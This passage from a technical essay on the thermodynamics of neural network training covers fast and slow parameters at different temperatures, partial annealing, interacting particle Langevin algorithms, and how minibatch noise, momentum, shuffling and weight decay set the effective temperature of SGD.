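p(θ)^(1/T_slow) × Z(θ)^r

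where Z(θ) no longer includes the prior on θ. At T_fast = 1 the prior and the marginal likelihood have the same power, r, so heating the slow parameters weakens both. To keep the prior at full strength, one can multiply its gradient by T_slow, and the density becomes p(θ) Z(θ)^r. Then r near 0 gives the prior and r = 1 the Bayesian posterior over θ. With no prior and no other limit on θ, the slow parameters at r = 0 wander off indefinitely and have no stationary distribution.

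The ratio r does not tell the whole story, because T_fast also appears inside Z(θ). For fast parameters near a minimum with curvature in every direction, the Laplace approximation gives

Z(θ)^r ∝ exp(−U\*(θ)/T_slow) × (det H(θ))^(−r/2)

where U\*(θ) is the lowest energy that x can reach at that θ, and H(θ) is the Hessian with respect to x at that point. The weight of the best fit depends on T_slow alone, and r determines the weight of the volume. If r approaches zero because T_fast does, θ is therefore not indifferent at all. It still favours good fits, by the factor exp(−U\*(θ)/T_slow), and ignores only how many settings of x achieve them.

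### An example with ten fast parameters

Compare two settings of θ with the same best loss. There are ten fast parameters, with curvature 1 in every direction at the first setting and curvature 100 at the second. Along each direction the first minimum is √100 = 10 times as wide, so Z is 10¹⁰ times as large. The odds in favour of the first setting are 10^(10r):

| r | odds in favour of the flatter setting |
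|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 |
| 1 | 10¹⁰ |
| 2 | 10²⁰ |

Even at r = 0.1, when the slow parameters are ten times as hot as the fast ones, the flatter setting is ten times as probable. With a thousand fast parameters instead of ten, the odds at r = 0.1 would be 10¹⁰⁰ to 1. In a large network, r would have to be very small for differences of this size to have little effect on the slow parameters.

If the sharper setting fits better, with an energy lower by Δ, the odds in favour of the flatter one become exp((23.0 T_fast − Δ)/T_slow), where 23.0 is the natural logarithm of 10¹⁰. T_fast and Δ determine which setting is more probable, and lowering T_slow only strengthens that preference. Shifting the balance between fit and volume therefore requires changing T_fast. With Δ = 15 and T_slow = 1, the flatter setting is favoured by about 3,060 to 1 at T_fast = 1, but the sharper one is favoured by about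 33 to 1 at T_fast = 0.5.

### Partial annealing in spin systems

Physicists derived the power law for simple neural networks in the early 1990s. In *Coupled Dynamics of Fast Neurons and Slow Interactions*, Coolen, Penney and Sherrington considered N neurons, each with a state σᵢ of +1 or −1, and a coupling Jᵢⱼ between every pair. The energy is −Σ Jᵢⱼσᵢσⱼ, so a positive coupling favours the same state in both neurons. The neurons flip quickly at one temperature while the couplings change slowly at another.

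The couplings follow Hebb's rule from neuroscience, by which a connection strengthens when the neurons at its two ends are active together. Each Jᵢⱼ drifts upwards in proportion to the average of σᵢσⱼ. That average is the derivative of T_fast log Z with respect to Jᵢⱼ, so Hebb's rule is the average force in the derivation above. A decay term stops the couplings from growing without limit. The stationary density of the couplings is Z(J)^r times a Gaussian with variance proportional to T_slow. The Gaussian comes from the decay term and acts as the prior.

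This gave a physical meaning to the replica trick, a mathematical device that physicists had used to average log Z over random couplings. They computed the average of Zᵏ for whole numbers k, which describes k copies of the neurons with the same couplings, then extended the result to fractional k and let k go to zero. In the coupled system, the number of copies is the temperature ratio r, which can have any positive value. The limit r → 0 is the "quenched" case, in which the couplings are random and do not depend on the neurons. The case r = 1 is "annealed", and physicists call the cases in between partial annealing. *Partial annealing of a coupled mean-field spin-glass model with an embedded pattern* (2010) states the underlying assumption, a complete separation of timescales between the fast and slow variables.

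Coolen and colleagues found that, as the neurons cool, order appears gradually when the ratio r is at most 2 but in a sudden jump when r is larger. They also observed that the argument applies beyond neurons, to any system with a Gibbs distribution whose energy has slowly changing parameters, as long as those parameters follow Langevin dynamics on the free energy.

Simulations support the theory when the fast and slow parameters change at very different speeds. Uezu, Abe and colleagues (2009), in *Statistical Mechanical Study on a Neural Network Model with Time Dependent Interactions*, simulated networks of 1,000 and 2,000 neurons that store three patterns in their couplings. Before each small change to the couplings, they updated all the neurons 500 times to let them settle and another 500 times to measure their correlations. The results agreed fairly well with the predictions, except near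 some transition temperatures, where the researchers attribute the differences to the networks' finite size. They also multiplied the Hebbian force by a coefficient, which has the effect of multiplying r by that coefficient. With T_slow = 0.1, raising the coefficient from 0 to 1.5 raised the highest temperature at which the network could hold a stored pattern from 0.58 to 1.07. So the power depends on how strongly the slow parameters respond to the fast ones, as well as on the two temperatures.

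Reversing the sign of Hebb's rule makes r negative, and the couplings then tend towards values that make Z low. Dotsenko, Franz and Mézard (1994), in *Partial Annealing and Overfrustration in Disordered-Systems*, showed that this favours "overfrustrated" systems, in which unusually many couplings push the neurons towards conflicting states.

Negative powers have recently proved useful for memory. In *Partial annealing and pattern decorrelation in associative neural networks*, Albanese, Alessandrelli and colleagues (2026) study the Hopfield network, which stores patterns in its couplings and recovers them from partial cues. They treat the patterns as the slow variables and derive the free energy directly for real r, without extending a formula from whole numbers, but assume that all replicas behave alike. When r is negative, the stored patterns gradually lose their correlations with one another.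 This reduces interference between memories and raises the capacity to one pattern per neuron, from about 0.14 in the standard model. In their simulations, the method also outperformed standard ways of decorrelating patterns.

This follows from the energy, which is −N/2 times the sum of the squared overlaps between the neurons' state and the patterns. That sum is at most 1 if the patterns are orthogonal but can reach 2 if two of them are identical, which lowers the energy and raises Z. A positive r therefore favours redundant memories. Whether a high Z is desirable depends on what the energy represents. Z measures how well a model predicts data only when exp(−U) is a likelihood times a prior.

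### When the speeds are comparable

The derivation requires x to equilibrate before θ moves. If the two groups move at similar speeds and have different temperatures, the stationary distribution is generally not a Gibbs distribution for U, and its marginal over θ is generally not proportional to Z(θ)^r.

The argument takes two lines. In a Gibbs distribution from Langevin dynamics, the flow of probability is zero at every point. With two temperatures, zero flow requires

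∂ log p/∂x = −(∂U/∂x)/T_fast and ∂ log p/∂θ = −(∂U/∂θ)/T_slow

Differentiating the left-hand equation with respect to θ and the right-hand one with respect to x must give the same result, because both give the mixed second derivative of log p. This is possible only if the temperatures are equal or the mixed derivative of U is zero. A zero mixed derivative means that x and θ don't influence each other. If neither condition holds, probability keeps circulating. The density can still be stationary, because as much probability flows into each point as flows out, but it now depends on the speeds of x and θ.

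To see the size of the effect, take U = ½(x − θ)² + ½x², where x is fast and θ is slow. Integrating out x at T_fast = 1 gives a Gaussian Z(θ) with variance 2, so Z(θ)^r has variance 2/r. If T_slow = 0.1, then r = 10 and the predicted variance of θ is 0.2. Because the forces are linear, the true variance can be calculated exactly in the limit of small steps, and it is T_slow + (T_fast + 2κT_slow)/(1 + 2κ).

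| speed ratio κ | variance of θ | power that would give this variance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 4.0 |
| 10 | 0.243 | 8.2 |
| 100 | 0.204 | 9.8 |
| no limit | 0.200 | 10 |

At equal speeds, the slow parameter behaves as if r were 4 instead of 10, because it picks up heat from the hotter fast parameter. A tenfold difference in speed removes most of the error. Only the variance changes in this example, because the distribution stays Gaussian. With a more complicated energy, the shape of the distribution would change too.

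### Copies in place of separated speeds

When r is a whole number K, the replica picture suggests a way around the problem. Akyıldız, Crucinio and colleagues (2023), in *Interacting Particle Langevin Algorithm for Maximum Marginal Likelihood Estimation*, run K copies of the fast parameters, x₁ to x_K, alongside a single θ:

θ ← θ − (h/K) Σ ∇_θU(xᵢ, θ) + √(2h/K) ξ₀

xᵢ ← xᵢ − h ∇ₓU(xᵢ, θ) + √(2h) ξᵢ

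At first sight this is another two-temperature system, with each xᵢ at temperature 1 and θ at 1/K. But the factor 1/K multiplies both the total force on θ and the variance of its noise, so it changes only the speed of θ. The whole system is ordinary Langevin dynamics at temperature 1, with the summed energy Σ U(xᵢ, θ). Its stationary distribution is therefore a Gibbs distribution, and integrating out the copies gives

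∫ … ∫ exp(−Σ U(xᵢ, θ)) dx₁ … dx_K = Z(θ)^K

This is exact in the limit of small steps, whatever the relative speeds. In the Gaussian example, ten copies give θ a variance of exactly 0.2, even if x and θ respond equally fast. The average of ten independent copies fluctuates only as much as one copy at a tenth of the temperature would, so θ no longer gains extra heat. Using ten copies requires storing and updating ten times as many fast parameters.

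How close does θ get to the value θ\* with the highest marginal likelihood? Akyıldız and colleagues bound the root-mean-square distance after s steps of size h by

√(2d_θ/(μK)) + e^(−μhs) [C₀ + √((d_x K + d_θ)/(μK))] + C₁ (1 + √(d_θ/K + d_x)) √h

Here d_θ and d_x are the numbers of slow parameters and of fast parameters per copy, and C₀ and C₁ are constants that don't depend on K. The term with K alone is the spread of Z(θ)^K around its peak, the exponential is the remaining effect of the starting point, and the last term comes from the finite step size. If the energy has smoother second derivatives, √h improves to h, but the dependence on the number of parameters gets worse. With 100 slow parameters and μ = 1, the spread term falls to 0.1 only at K = 20,000.

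The proof assumes that the gradient of U changes at a bounded rate and that U is strongly convex in x and θ jointly, with minimum curvature μ. Under the same assumptions, the bound also holds for minibatch gradients if they are correct on average and their variance doesn't grow too fast with the size of the parameters. *Taming the Interacting Particle Langevin Algorithm* (Johnston, Makras and Sabanis, 2024) allows gradients that grow much faster than linearly, by scaling down steps that would otherwise make the algorithm unstable, but it still assumes strong convexity.

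No ordinary neural network with hidden units has a strongly convex energy. A strongly convex energy has only one minimum, but swapping two hidden units leaves the network's output unchanged, so each good solution has duplicates elsewhere. Without convexity, the formula Z(θ)^K still gives the stationary distribution, provided that the density has a finite integral and the dynamics are well behaved. However, the theorem then gives no bound on how long the algorithm takes to reach that distribution.

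Akyıldız and colleagues fitted a logistic regression with three slow parameters to 900 synthetic binary responses, using 10, 100 and 500 copies. They compared their algorithm with an earlier one that has no noise in θ. The two performed the same, and increasing the number of copies improved both. Without that noise, however, the system no longer has the stationary distribution above. If the marginal likelihood has several peaks, a noiseless θ can stop at one of them regardless of how it compares with the others.

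Large datasets reduce the need for copies. Marks, Wang and Akyildiz (2025), in *Learning Latent Energy-Based Models via Interacting Particle Langevin Dynamics*, train generative models in which every example has its own hidden variables, and they run K copies of these for each of n examples. The stationary density of the shared parameters is the marginal likelihood of the whole dataset to the power K, and the term for the spread in their bound is √(d_θ/(μnK)). With 100 shared parameters, μ = 1 and 10,000 examples, this term is 0.1 even with a single copy per example. A single copy corresponds to r = 1, the ordinary joint distribution, which is narrow here because there is so much data. Their proof also requires strong convexity. The theorem doesn't cover their image experiments, which use neural networks and replace the plain updates of the shared parameters with Adam, an optimiser that adapts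 its step sizes.

### Learning a prior with a single chain

A system with very many fast parameters may not need copies. *Dynamical mean-field analysis of adaptive Langevin diffusions* (Fan, Ko and colleagues, 2025) studies linear regression with a large number of coefficients, all drawn from the same unknown prior. The coefficients follow Langevin dynamics at T = 1, while the parameters of the prior follow gradient ascent, without added noise, on the average log prior density of the current coefficients. This corresponds to T_slow = 0, or infinite r.

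The prior's updates depend on an average over all the coefficients, and in high dimensions this average hardly fluctuates. A single snapshot of many coefficients therefore replaces the long time average used in the derivation of Z^r. Fan and colleagues analyse the limit in which the numbers of observations and coefficients grow in proportion, with random, independent regression inputs. They show that the prior parameters converge to a critical point of the limiting free energy in a time that doesn't grow with the dimension.

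The result requires the posterior over the coefficients to satisfy a log-Sobolev inequality throughout the run, a condition under which Langevin dynamics quickly loses its dependence on its starting point. This holds, for example, if the noise in the data is high enough or the sample is large enough. Even then, the critical point need not be the best one, and the paper includes models with more than one. The mechanism may also be relevant to neural networks, where thousands of weights may together exert a force on a single slow parameter, but it is unclear whether those weights are independent enough for their average to be steady.

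### A slow copy of the whole network

In all these examples, some parameters are slow and others are fast. One can also apply the idea to an entire network, by giving every weight a slow partner. Let x be the weights of a fast network with energy f(x), and let θ be a slow set of weights of the same size, joined to x by a spring:

U(x, θ) = f(x) + (γ/2) |x − θ|²

Here Z(θ) measures how much low-energy volume lies near θ, and γ determines what counts as near. The logarithm of Z(θ) is the local entropy. The average force on θ is γ(⟨x⟩ − θ), where ⟨x⟩ is the average position of the fast weights, so the update only needs to move θ towards that average.

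*Entropy-SGD* (2016) turns this into a training algorithm with two loops. The inner loop runs Langevin dynamics on the fast weights to estimate their average, and the outer loop then moves the slow weights. The algorithm minimises the negative local entropy instead of the ordinary loss, which should lead it towards wide valleys.

The preference for wide valleys depends on r. At r = 1, x and θ have an ordinary joint Gibbs distribution, and θ is a sample of x plus Gaussian noise of variance T/γ. Apart from this noise, the slow weights visit each valley as often as they would under plain Langevin dynamics. An additional preference for volume appears only when r is above 1 and the slow weights are colder than the fast ones, as in an outer loop that aims at the maximum.

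The preference for flat minima also depends on the stiffness of the spring, γ. Consider again two minima with equal loss, with curvature 1 and 100 in each of ten directions. At the bottom of each, the curvature that enters the integral over x is that of the loss plus that of the spring, so the ratio of the two values of Z is ((100 + γ)/(1 + γ))⁵. At γ = 0.01 this is about 9.5 × 10⁹, close to the 10¹⁰ without a spring. At γ = 100 it is only about 30, because the spring is too stiff to let the fast weights spread across the flat valley. But a loose spring can let the fast weights move into other valleys, and their average may then lie somewhere with a high loss.

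Running several fast networks attached to the same centre combines this idea with the method of copies. With K networks at one temperature, the centre has the stationary density Z(θ)^K. *Unreasonable Effectiveness of Learning Neural Networks* (2016) presents such a scheme under the name replicated SGD. A single-layer network trained this way could learn at least 0.7 random patterns per weight, and the paper's theoretical analysis suggests that the algorithm comes close to the maximum capacity.

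The paper connects this to Elastic Averaged SGD, which other researchers had developed to train deep networks on several machines at once. That method also pulls each machine's copy of the network towards a common reference. The copies improved training error, test error and speed of convergence. They plausibly did so by finding broad regions of low loss, but the experiments also used momentum and other techniques, so the cause is hard to isolate. Neither method adds exactly the noise that the theorem requires, so Z(θ)^K is at best an approximation for them.

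### Which parameters of an ordinary network are slow?

Ordinary training has no explicit division into fast and slow parameters, though the shape of the loss can create one. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Thermodynamic Laws for Large Language Model Training*, describe the loss of a language model as a river at the bottom of a steep valley. The weights bounce quickly between the valley walls while they drift slowly along the river. In their two-parameter model the loss is c(θ) + ½a(θ)x², where x is the position across the valley and θ the position along the river. If x is in equilibrium at temperature T, the average force along the river is

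−c′(θ) − (T/2) a′(θ)/a(θ)

The term with a(θ) pushes θ towards wider parts of the valley, even when the riverbed is level. It is the gradient of the volume part of T log Z(θ), and Liu and colleagues call it an entropic force.

They also estimated how many directions are steep. They trained a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 for 10,000 steps and varied the final learning rate. Except at very low values, the final loss rose linearly with this rate, as it should if the fast directions are in equilibrium and the learning rate acts as their temperature. From the slope they estimated about 5 million steep directions, 4% of the total. This estimate is rough because it relies on a formula for an optimiser that uses only the sign of each gradient, a simplification of the Adam optimiser they used.

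If the steep and flat directions have the same temperature, the exponent r of the marginal likelihood is 1 and the stationary distribution is the joint Gibbs distribution, however slowly the parameters move along the flat directions. For r to exceed 1, the flat directions must have a lower temperature than the steep ones. This is conceivable for SGD, because its noise depends on direction. With no noise along the flat directions, r would be infinite.

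Different learning rates could also give parameters different temperatures. In Liu and colleagues' model of SGD, the learning rate sets both a parameter's speed and its temperature. If some layers have a learning rate ten times lower than the rest, as is common in fine-tuning, and the gradient noise is equally strong everywhere, those layers are ten times slower and ten times colder, so r would be about 10. The Gaussian example suggests that a tenfold difference in speed is enough for the power law to be roughly right. But this inference treats minibatch noise as Langevin noise and assumes that the fast layers have time to equilibrate.

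In *Partitioned Integrators for Thermodynamic Parameterization of Neural Networks* (2019), Leimkuhler, Matthews and Vlaar trained small networks with one hidden layer by Langevin methods with momentum, setting each layer's temperature directly. In several experiments they found it best to keep the output layer cold, even at zero temperature, and the hidden layer slightly warmer. They conjecture that training converges faster because the warm hidden weights can explore many low-loss states. If the hidden weights also equilibrated much faster than the output weights, the output weights would be the slow parameters, with r above 1. But a difference in temperature doesn't by itself create a difference in speed, so these experiments don't test the power law.

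One could equally well make the output layer fast. With squared loss and fixed hidden weights, the loss is quadratic in the output weights, so they can't get stuck in a poor local minimum. Theorists already study two-layer networks whose parameters train at very different speeds. According to *Singular perturbations and hierarchical learning in two-layer neural networks* (2026), earlier experiments on a network of this kind showed that training can fail to converge if the output weights and the biases don't learn at separate speeds. But these models use gradient flow, which has no noise, so T_fast = 0 and the slow parameters respond only to the lowest loss that the fast ones can reach, not to the volume of good solutions.

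Settings outside the network, such as the strength of weight decay, change more slowly than any weight, because researchers usually change them only between runs. In Bayesian terms, the strength of weight decay is the precision of a Gaussian prior, so it is a natural candidate for empirical Bayes. But researchers tend to choose it by the loss on held-out data, which can favour a different value from the one with the highest marginal likelihood. The force T_fast ∇ log Z does not affect this choice.

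## What is the temperature of stochastic gradient descent?

In Langevin dynamics, the user sets the temperature by choosing how much noise to add. Plain SGD has no such setting. Its only randomness is the error in the minibatch gradient, and if this error acts like Langevin noise, its size determines a temperature.

### Temperature from minibatch noise

Take the gradient of a single example's loss with respect to one parameter, and let c be its variance across the training examples. The simplest assumption is that c is the same for every parameter and at every point, and that errors in different parameters are uncorrelated. Averaging over B independent examples divides the variance by B. SGD then multiplies the gradient by η, so the noise in one step has variance η²c/B. A Langevin step of size η on the mean loss has noise of variance 2ηT. The two are equal when

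T = ηc/(2B)

With the mean loss as the energy, the Bayesian posterior is the Gibbs distribution at T = 1/n. The relative temperature, which is 1 when SGD samples from the posterior, is therefore

τ = nT = nηc/(2B)

For n = 50,000, η = 0.1 and B = 128, τ is about 19.5c, so SGD is hotter than the posterior if c is above 0.051 and colder if c is below that.

| change to the settings | relative temperature τ |
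|---|---|
| none | 19.5c |
| halve η | 9.8c |
| double B | 9.8c |
| halve η and double B | 4.9c |
| double n | 39c |

Doubling the dataset leaves T unchanged, but it narrows the posterior, so τ doubles.

The value of c matters as much as the settings, and it can be tiny. Suppose the gradient variances of all the parameters add up to 10. With 1,000 parameters, c is 0.01 and τ is about 0.2. With ten million, c is 10⁻⁶ and τ is about 0.00002. A smaller τ means SGD gives up less fit for volume. If two minima again have curvatures that differ by a factor of 4 in 100 directions, SGD favours the wider one until its nL is higher by 69τ. That is a difference in mean loss of 0.027 at c = 1, and a millionth of that at c = 10⁻⁶.

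In the formula, dividing the learning rate by some factor lowers the temperature as much as multiplying the batch size by that factor. *Nonreversible Gauge Fields in Fokker–Planck Dynamics* (2026) notes that practitioners can often increase the batch size during training instead of lowering the learning rate, with similar training and test curves. A pass through the data has n/B steps of size η, so its total step length is ηn/B. Since τ is c/2 times this length, cooling SGD always means moving less per pass.

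Lowering the learning rate η in SGD also lowers the temperature, whereas in Langevin dynamics the step size can shrink while T stays fixed. *Phase diagram and eigenvalue dynamics of stochastic gradient descent* (2025) explains that the continuous-time limit keeps its noise only if η and the batch size B go to zero together at a fixed ratio. A batch must contain at least one example, so a real run can't reach this limit, and its steps at a given temperature always have finite size. The temperature formula also assumes that the noise is roughly equal in every direction, which *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) describes as a special case.

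### The learning rate that best matches the posterior

Setting τ = 1 gives η = 2B/(nc). Mandt, Hoffman and Blei (2017), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, derived a more general version of this rule that lets the noise differ between directions. They assumed that the noise is Gaussian with a constant covariance matrix C near the minimum, and that the steps are small enough for a continuous-time approximation. They also assumed that SGD stays where the loss is quadratic, with positive curvature in every direction.

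Under these assumptions both the posterior and the stationary distribution of SGD are Gaussians centred on the minimum. Mandt and colleagues chose the learning rate that minimises the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from one to the other, a measure of mismatch that is zero only when two distributions are identical. For d parameters the answer is

η\* = 2Bd/(n Tr C)

where Tr C is the sum of the gradient variances. Since Tr C/d is the average variance, this is the rule τ = 1 with c replaced by its average.

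Mandt and colleagues fitted a linear regression to wine ratings with 11 features, and the best single learning rate left a KL divergence of 18.7 between SGD's distribution and the posterior. On a protein dataset with eight features, the divergence was 1,000.9. When they replaced the single learning rate with the matrix (2B/n)C⁻¹, which in theory gives the exact posterior, the divergences fell to 0.7 and 1.8. So SGD's distribution can have the right average temperature but a badly wrong shape, even in a regression with few parameters. If the model is correct, C equals the Hessian, and SGD with a single learning rate spreads equally in all directions, while the posterior is wider where the curvature is lower.

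The assumption of a quadratic minimum limits the theorem more than the mismatch in shape does. Under this assumption, the theorem describes only how SGD spreads within one valley. Whether training favours regions of high marginal likelihood depends on how often SGD visits different valleys. The assumption also excludes the flat directions that are common in neural networks.

Negrea, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Tuning Stochastic Gradient Algorithms for Statistical Inference via Large-Sample Asymptotics*, later proved the large-sample limit that Mandt and colleagues had reached by heuristic arguments. They let the dataset grow while the number of parameters stays fixed, and do not require a convex loss or a correct model. Their tuning for sampling from the posterior agrees with the matrix rule above. They also corrected the earlier paper's claim that averaging SGD's parameters over one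 pass through the data can give one true posterior sample. The earlier argument dropped terms that are not small after a single pass.

Mandt and colleagues also used SGD to learn settings such as the strength of a prior. The parameters keep the learning rate η\*, while the settings are updated along their own gradient with a learning rate that shrinks towards zero. This approximately maximises the marginal likelihood over the settings. The method is close to the system of fast and slow parameters at very large r, but with SGD's approximate posterior in place of an exact one.

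### Momentum and shuffled data

Most practitioners run SGD with momentum, in which each step adds the new gradient step to β times the previous step. A single gradient then moves the parameters by η at first, by ηβ at the next step, and so on, for a total of η/(1 − β). Over long times momentum therefore acts like a higher learning rate, and

T = ηc/(2B(1 − β))

At the common value β = 0.9, the temperature is ten times higher, so τ in the example rises from 19.5c to 195c. Mandt and colleagues showed that, in their quadratic setting, momentum changes the size of the stationary distribution but not its shape.

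Finite steps make the variance along a direction of curvature k slightly larger than T/k. *Correlated Noise in Epoch-Based Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Kühn and Rosenow, 2023) gives the variance as T/k multiplied by 1/(1 − ηk/(2(1 + β))). For ηk = 0.1, the variance exceeds T/k by about 5% without momentum, as it does for Langevin dynamics, and by about 2.7% at β = 0.9.

The derivation of T assumed that SGD draws every training example independently. If a batch can't contain the same training example twice, the noise variance is multiplied by 1 − B/n. This reduces the variance by only 0.26% in the worked example, but it removes the noise when the batch is the whole dataset.

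Shuffling has a larger effect. Most training runs use each example exactly once per epoch. If the parameters hardly move during an epoch, the gradient errors of its minibatches must add up to zero, because together the minibatches give the exact gradient. An error in one direction therefore makes later errors in the opposite direction slightly more likely.

Whether this matters depends on curvature. Along a steep direction the parameters return to the minimum quickly and forget each error before the compensating ones arrive. Along a flat direction they remember the whole epoch, and most of the errors cancel. Kühn and Rosenow place the crossover at a curvature of

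k_c = 3(1 − β)/(ηM)

where M is the number of batches per epoch. Above k_c the ordinary formula holds. Below it the variance, and with it the effective temperature, is lower by the factor k/k_c. With 391 batches per epoch, η = 0.1 and no momentum, k_c is about 0.077, so a direction of curvature 0.001 is about 77 times colder than the formula for T implies.

To test this, Kühn and Rosenow trained a small convolutional network with about 137,000 parameters on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs. After 100 epochs they kept the learning rate constant for another 20 and tracked the weights along the 5,000 most curved directions. The correlations in the noise matched the prediction closely. Below the crossover, the variance of the weights fell with curvature almost exactly as predicted for noise that is weaker in flat directions. But the weights drifted steadily throughout, so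 Kühn and Rosenow had to subtract this drift before comparing the variances with a theory that assumes stationarity.

Shuffling thus makes the flat, slow directions colder than the steep, fast ones, which gives a temperature ratio r above 1. This would strengthen the preference for volume if the power law applied. But its derivation requires the noise at each step to be independent of earlier noise, and shuffling lowers the temperature by making the noise dependent across steps.

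### Weight decay and the implied prior

Weight decay adds (w/2)|θ|² to the mean loss, where w sets its strength. The whole energy, including this term, is divided by the temperature T, so the implied prior is a Gaussian with variance T/w. Halving the learning rate halves T and therefore the variance of the prior, even though w is unchanged.

With n = 50,000 and w = 0.0001, the prior variance at τ = 1 is 0.2. If the learning rate rises until τ = 10, the variance becomes 2 and each training example counts a tenth as much. A region's weight is still its prior mass times its marginal likelihood, but both are now computed under a different model. Keeping the prior fixed as the temperature changes requires changing w in proportion to T.

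### Measuring temperature from loss and entropy

The formula for T relies on an assumption about the noise. In principle one can avoid it by measuring the temperature from the distribution itself. The Gibbs distribution minimises the free energy F = U − TS, where U is the expected loss and S the entropy. For any distribution p over the parameters,

U(p) − T S(p) = −T log Z_T + T × KL(p, Gibbs distribution)

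where Z_T is the integral of exp(−L/T). The KL divergence is zero only when p is the Gibbs distribution, so that is where the minimum lies.

*SGD as Free Energy Minimization* (Sadrtdinov, Klimov and colleagues, 2025) proposes that, in real training, SGD with a constant learning rate minimises U − TS, at a temperature T that rises with the learning rate. It estimates T from the data as the slope dU/dS between successive learning rates.

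The researchers trained a four-layer convolutional network and ResNet-18 on the image datasets CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Each network had a narrow version, too small to fit all the training examples, and a wide version that could fit them all. Normalisation layers made every network scale-invariant, meaning that its output depends on the direction of the weight vector but not on its length. After each step, the researchers moved the weights back to a sphere of radius 1, because a change in length would alter the effective learning rate. They drew each batch of 128 examples independently instead of in epochs, and trained the convolutional networks for 1.6 million steps.

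Entropy is hard to estimate in so many dimensions. Sadrtdinov and colleagues took 1,000 weight vectors from a run, linked each to its 50 nearest neighbours, and computed

S = D log(total length of the links) − (D − 1) log 1,000

where D is the number of weights. This leaves out an unknown constant, which doesn't affect the slope. With the numbers of vectors and links fixed, the estimate is just D times the logarithm of the average distance between neighbours, plus a constant. It measures how widely the weights spread, and is much less sensitive to the shape of the distribution.

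In the narrow networks, both loss and entropy settled at levels that rose with the learning rate. For the narrow convolutional network on CIFAR-10, the estimated temperature rose steadily as the learning rate increased from 0.00018 to 0.01, roughly following a power law. At much higher rates, the weights moved almost at random over the sphere and the entropy stopped rising. The wide networks behaved similarly at moderate learning rates. At low learning rates, their loss and entropy kept falling, and the estimated temperature fell towards zero.

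This is probably because c is not constant. When a network can fit every example perfectly, the gradient of each example vanishes at the optimum, so the minibatch noise does too. Sadrtdinov and colleagues illustrate this with a loss on an ordinary sphere, where each training example is a great circle and its loss is the squared distance from the circle's plane. Two great circles always cross, and SGD with a small learning rate converged to a crossing point. Three generally have no point in common, and SGD kept fluctuating around the point with the lowest average loss. In the wide convolutional network, the gradients of individual examples shrank more slowly than the full gradient, which suggests that the network was not yet close to a perfect fit.

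These results support the idea that the learning rate controls a trade-off between loss and spread. They are weaker evidence for a Gibbs distribution, because the test compares each stationary distribution only with those at other learning rates. Suppose SGD has a Gaussian distribution around a quadratic minimum, with variance ηaᵢ along a direction of curvature kᵢ. The expected excess loss is then (η/2) Σ kᵢaᵢ and the entropy is (D/2) log η plus a constant, so the slope is

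dU/dS = (η/D) Σ kᵢaᵢ

This rises with η for any values of aᵢ, but the distribution is a Gibbs distribution for the training loss only if kᵢaᵢ is the same for every i. An SGD run whose distribution has entirely the wrong shape would therefore pass this test. The experiments also varied only the learning rate, so they do not test the dependence on batch size.

### Scale-invariant networks as an ideal gas

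Ordinary training lets the length of the weight vector change, so in scale-invariant networks weight decay helps to set the temperature. It can't act as a prior over what the network computes, because the length doesn't affect the output.

The loss doesn't change along the weight vector, so the gradient is always at right angles to it, and by Pythagoras' theorem every gradient step makes the vector longer. Weight decay shortens it. Let r\* be the length at which the two effects balance, and let σ² be the minibatch noise variance per direction at length 1, which already includes the division by B. For d weights,

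r\*⁴ = ησ²(d − 1)/(2w)

A step of a given size turns a long vector less than a short one, and gradients are also smaller at greater length, so the learning rate that matters for the direction is η/r\*². If the noise is equal in all directions, the direction has a Gibbs distribution with temperature

T = ησ²/(2r\*²) = √(ησ²w/(2(d − 1)))

Once the length has adjusted, halving the learning rate lowers the temperature by a factor of only 1.4, and doubling the weight decay raises it by the same factor.

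Sadrtdinov, Lobacheva and colleagues (2025) noticed that these formulas have the form of the ideal gas law. Their paper, *Can Stationary Distributions of Scale-Invariant Neural Networks Be Described by the Thermodynamics…*, treats the weight decay w as the pressure p and r\*²/2 as the volume V. Then pV = RT, with (d − 1)/2 as the gas constant R. Stronger weight decay compresses the weights as pressure compresses a gas. The analogy also predicts how the entropy S responds to the two settings:

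∂S/∂log η − ∂S/∂log w = (d − 1)/2

The predictions held in a simulation with three parameters and artificial noise of equal size in all directions. The researchers then trained a thin ResNet-18 with 43,692 weights on CIFAR-10 for a million steps at each combination of learning rate and weight decay. The length of the weight vector followed the formula closely, except when both settings were large, because the finite step size then made it longer than predicted. The entropy relation held to within about 3% after they smoothed the noisy entropy estimates.

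The theory treats the noise variance σ² as constant, but it varied with the settings, mainly with the product ηw, so the formulas needed measured values. At a weight decay of 0.1, the temperature even fell as the learning rate increased from 0.1 to about 0.3, then rose again at higher rates.

The entropy relation can fit well without a Gibbs distribution. The total entropy is the entropy of the direction plus (d − 1) log r\*. If the distribution of directions depends on the settings only through ηw, its entropy changes at the same rate with log η as with log w, so subtracting the two rates of change cancels its contribution. The remaining term gives exactly (d − 1)/2, because r\* is proportional to (η/w)^(1/4). This holds even if σ² varies, provided that it too depends only on ηw. Because the noise in real networks differs by direction, Sadrtdinov and colleagues replace the training loss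 with an unknown energy, so they can't directly check whether training minimises the corresponding free energy.

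## Does the noise of real optimisers produce a Gibbs distribution?

The formula for T assumes that minibatch noise is equally strong in every direction and at every point in parameter space. In neural networks the noise varies with both, so the stationary distribution of plain SGD is generally not the Gibbs distribution of the training loss. SGD can therefore favour different solutions from those with the highest marginal likelihood, even if it runs long enough to reach its stationary distribution.

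### Unequal noise and the effective energy

Minibatch noise comes from differences between the gradients of individual training examples. With n examples, these differences span at most n − 1 directions. A network with a million parameters and 50,000 examples therefore has no minibatch noise in at least 950,001 directions.

Chaudhari and Soatto (2017), in *Stochastic gradient descent performs variational inference, converges to limit cycles*, measured the covariance matrix of the gradients in small networks trained on handwritten digits and colour photographs. Its rank, the number of directions with noticeable noise, was between 0.3% and 2% of the number of parameters. The strength of the noise varied enormously even among those directions. This pattern hardly changed between the first fifth of training and the end.

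They describe the effect of such noise with an effective energy Φ(θ) = −T log p(θ), where p is SGD's stationary density. By definition, this density is a Gibbs distribution for Φ, but not necessarily for the loss. Under their assumptions, Φ equals the loss if and only if the noise has the same strength in every direction and at every point. The "only if" has a harmless exception, since extra noise in a parameter leaves the density unchanged if the parameter has a bounded range and the loss doesn't depend on it.

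With unequal noise, SGD still minimises an average energy minus T times an entropy, so a region's volume still affects its weight. But the energy is now Φ, and the weight is the integral of exp(−Φ/T) over the region, which no longer equals the region's prior mass times its marginal likelihood.

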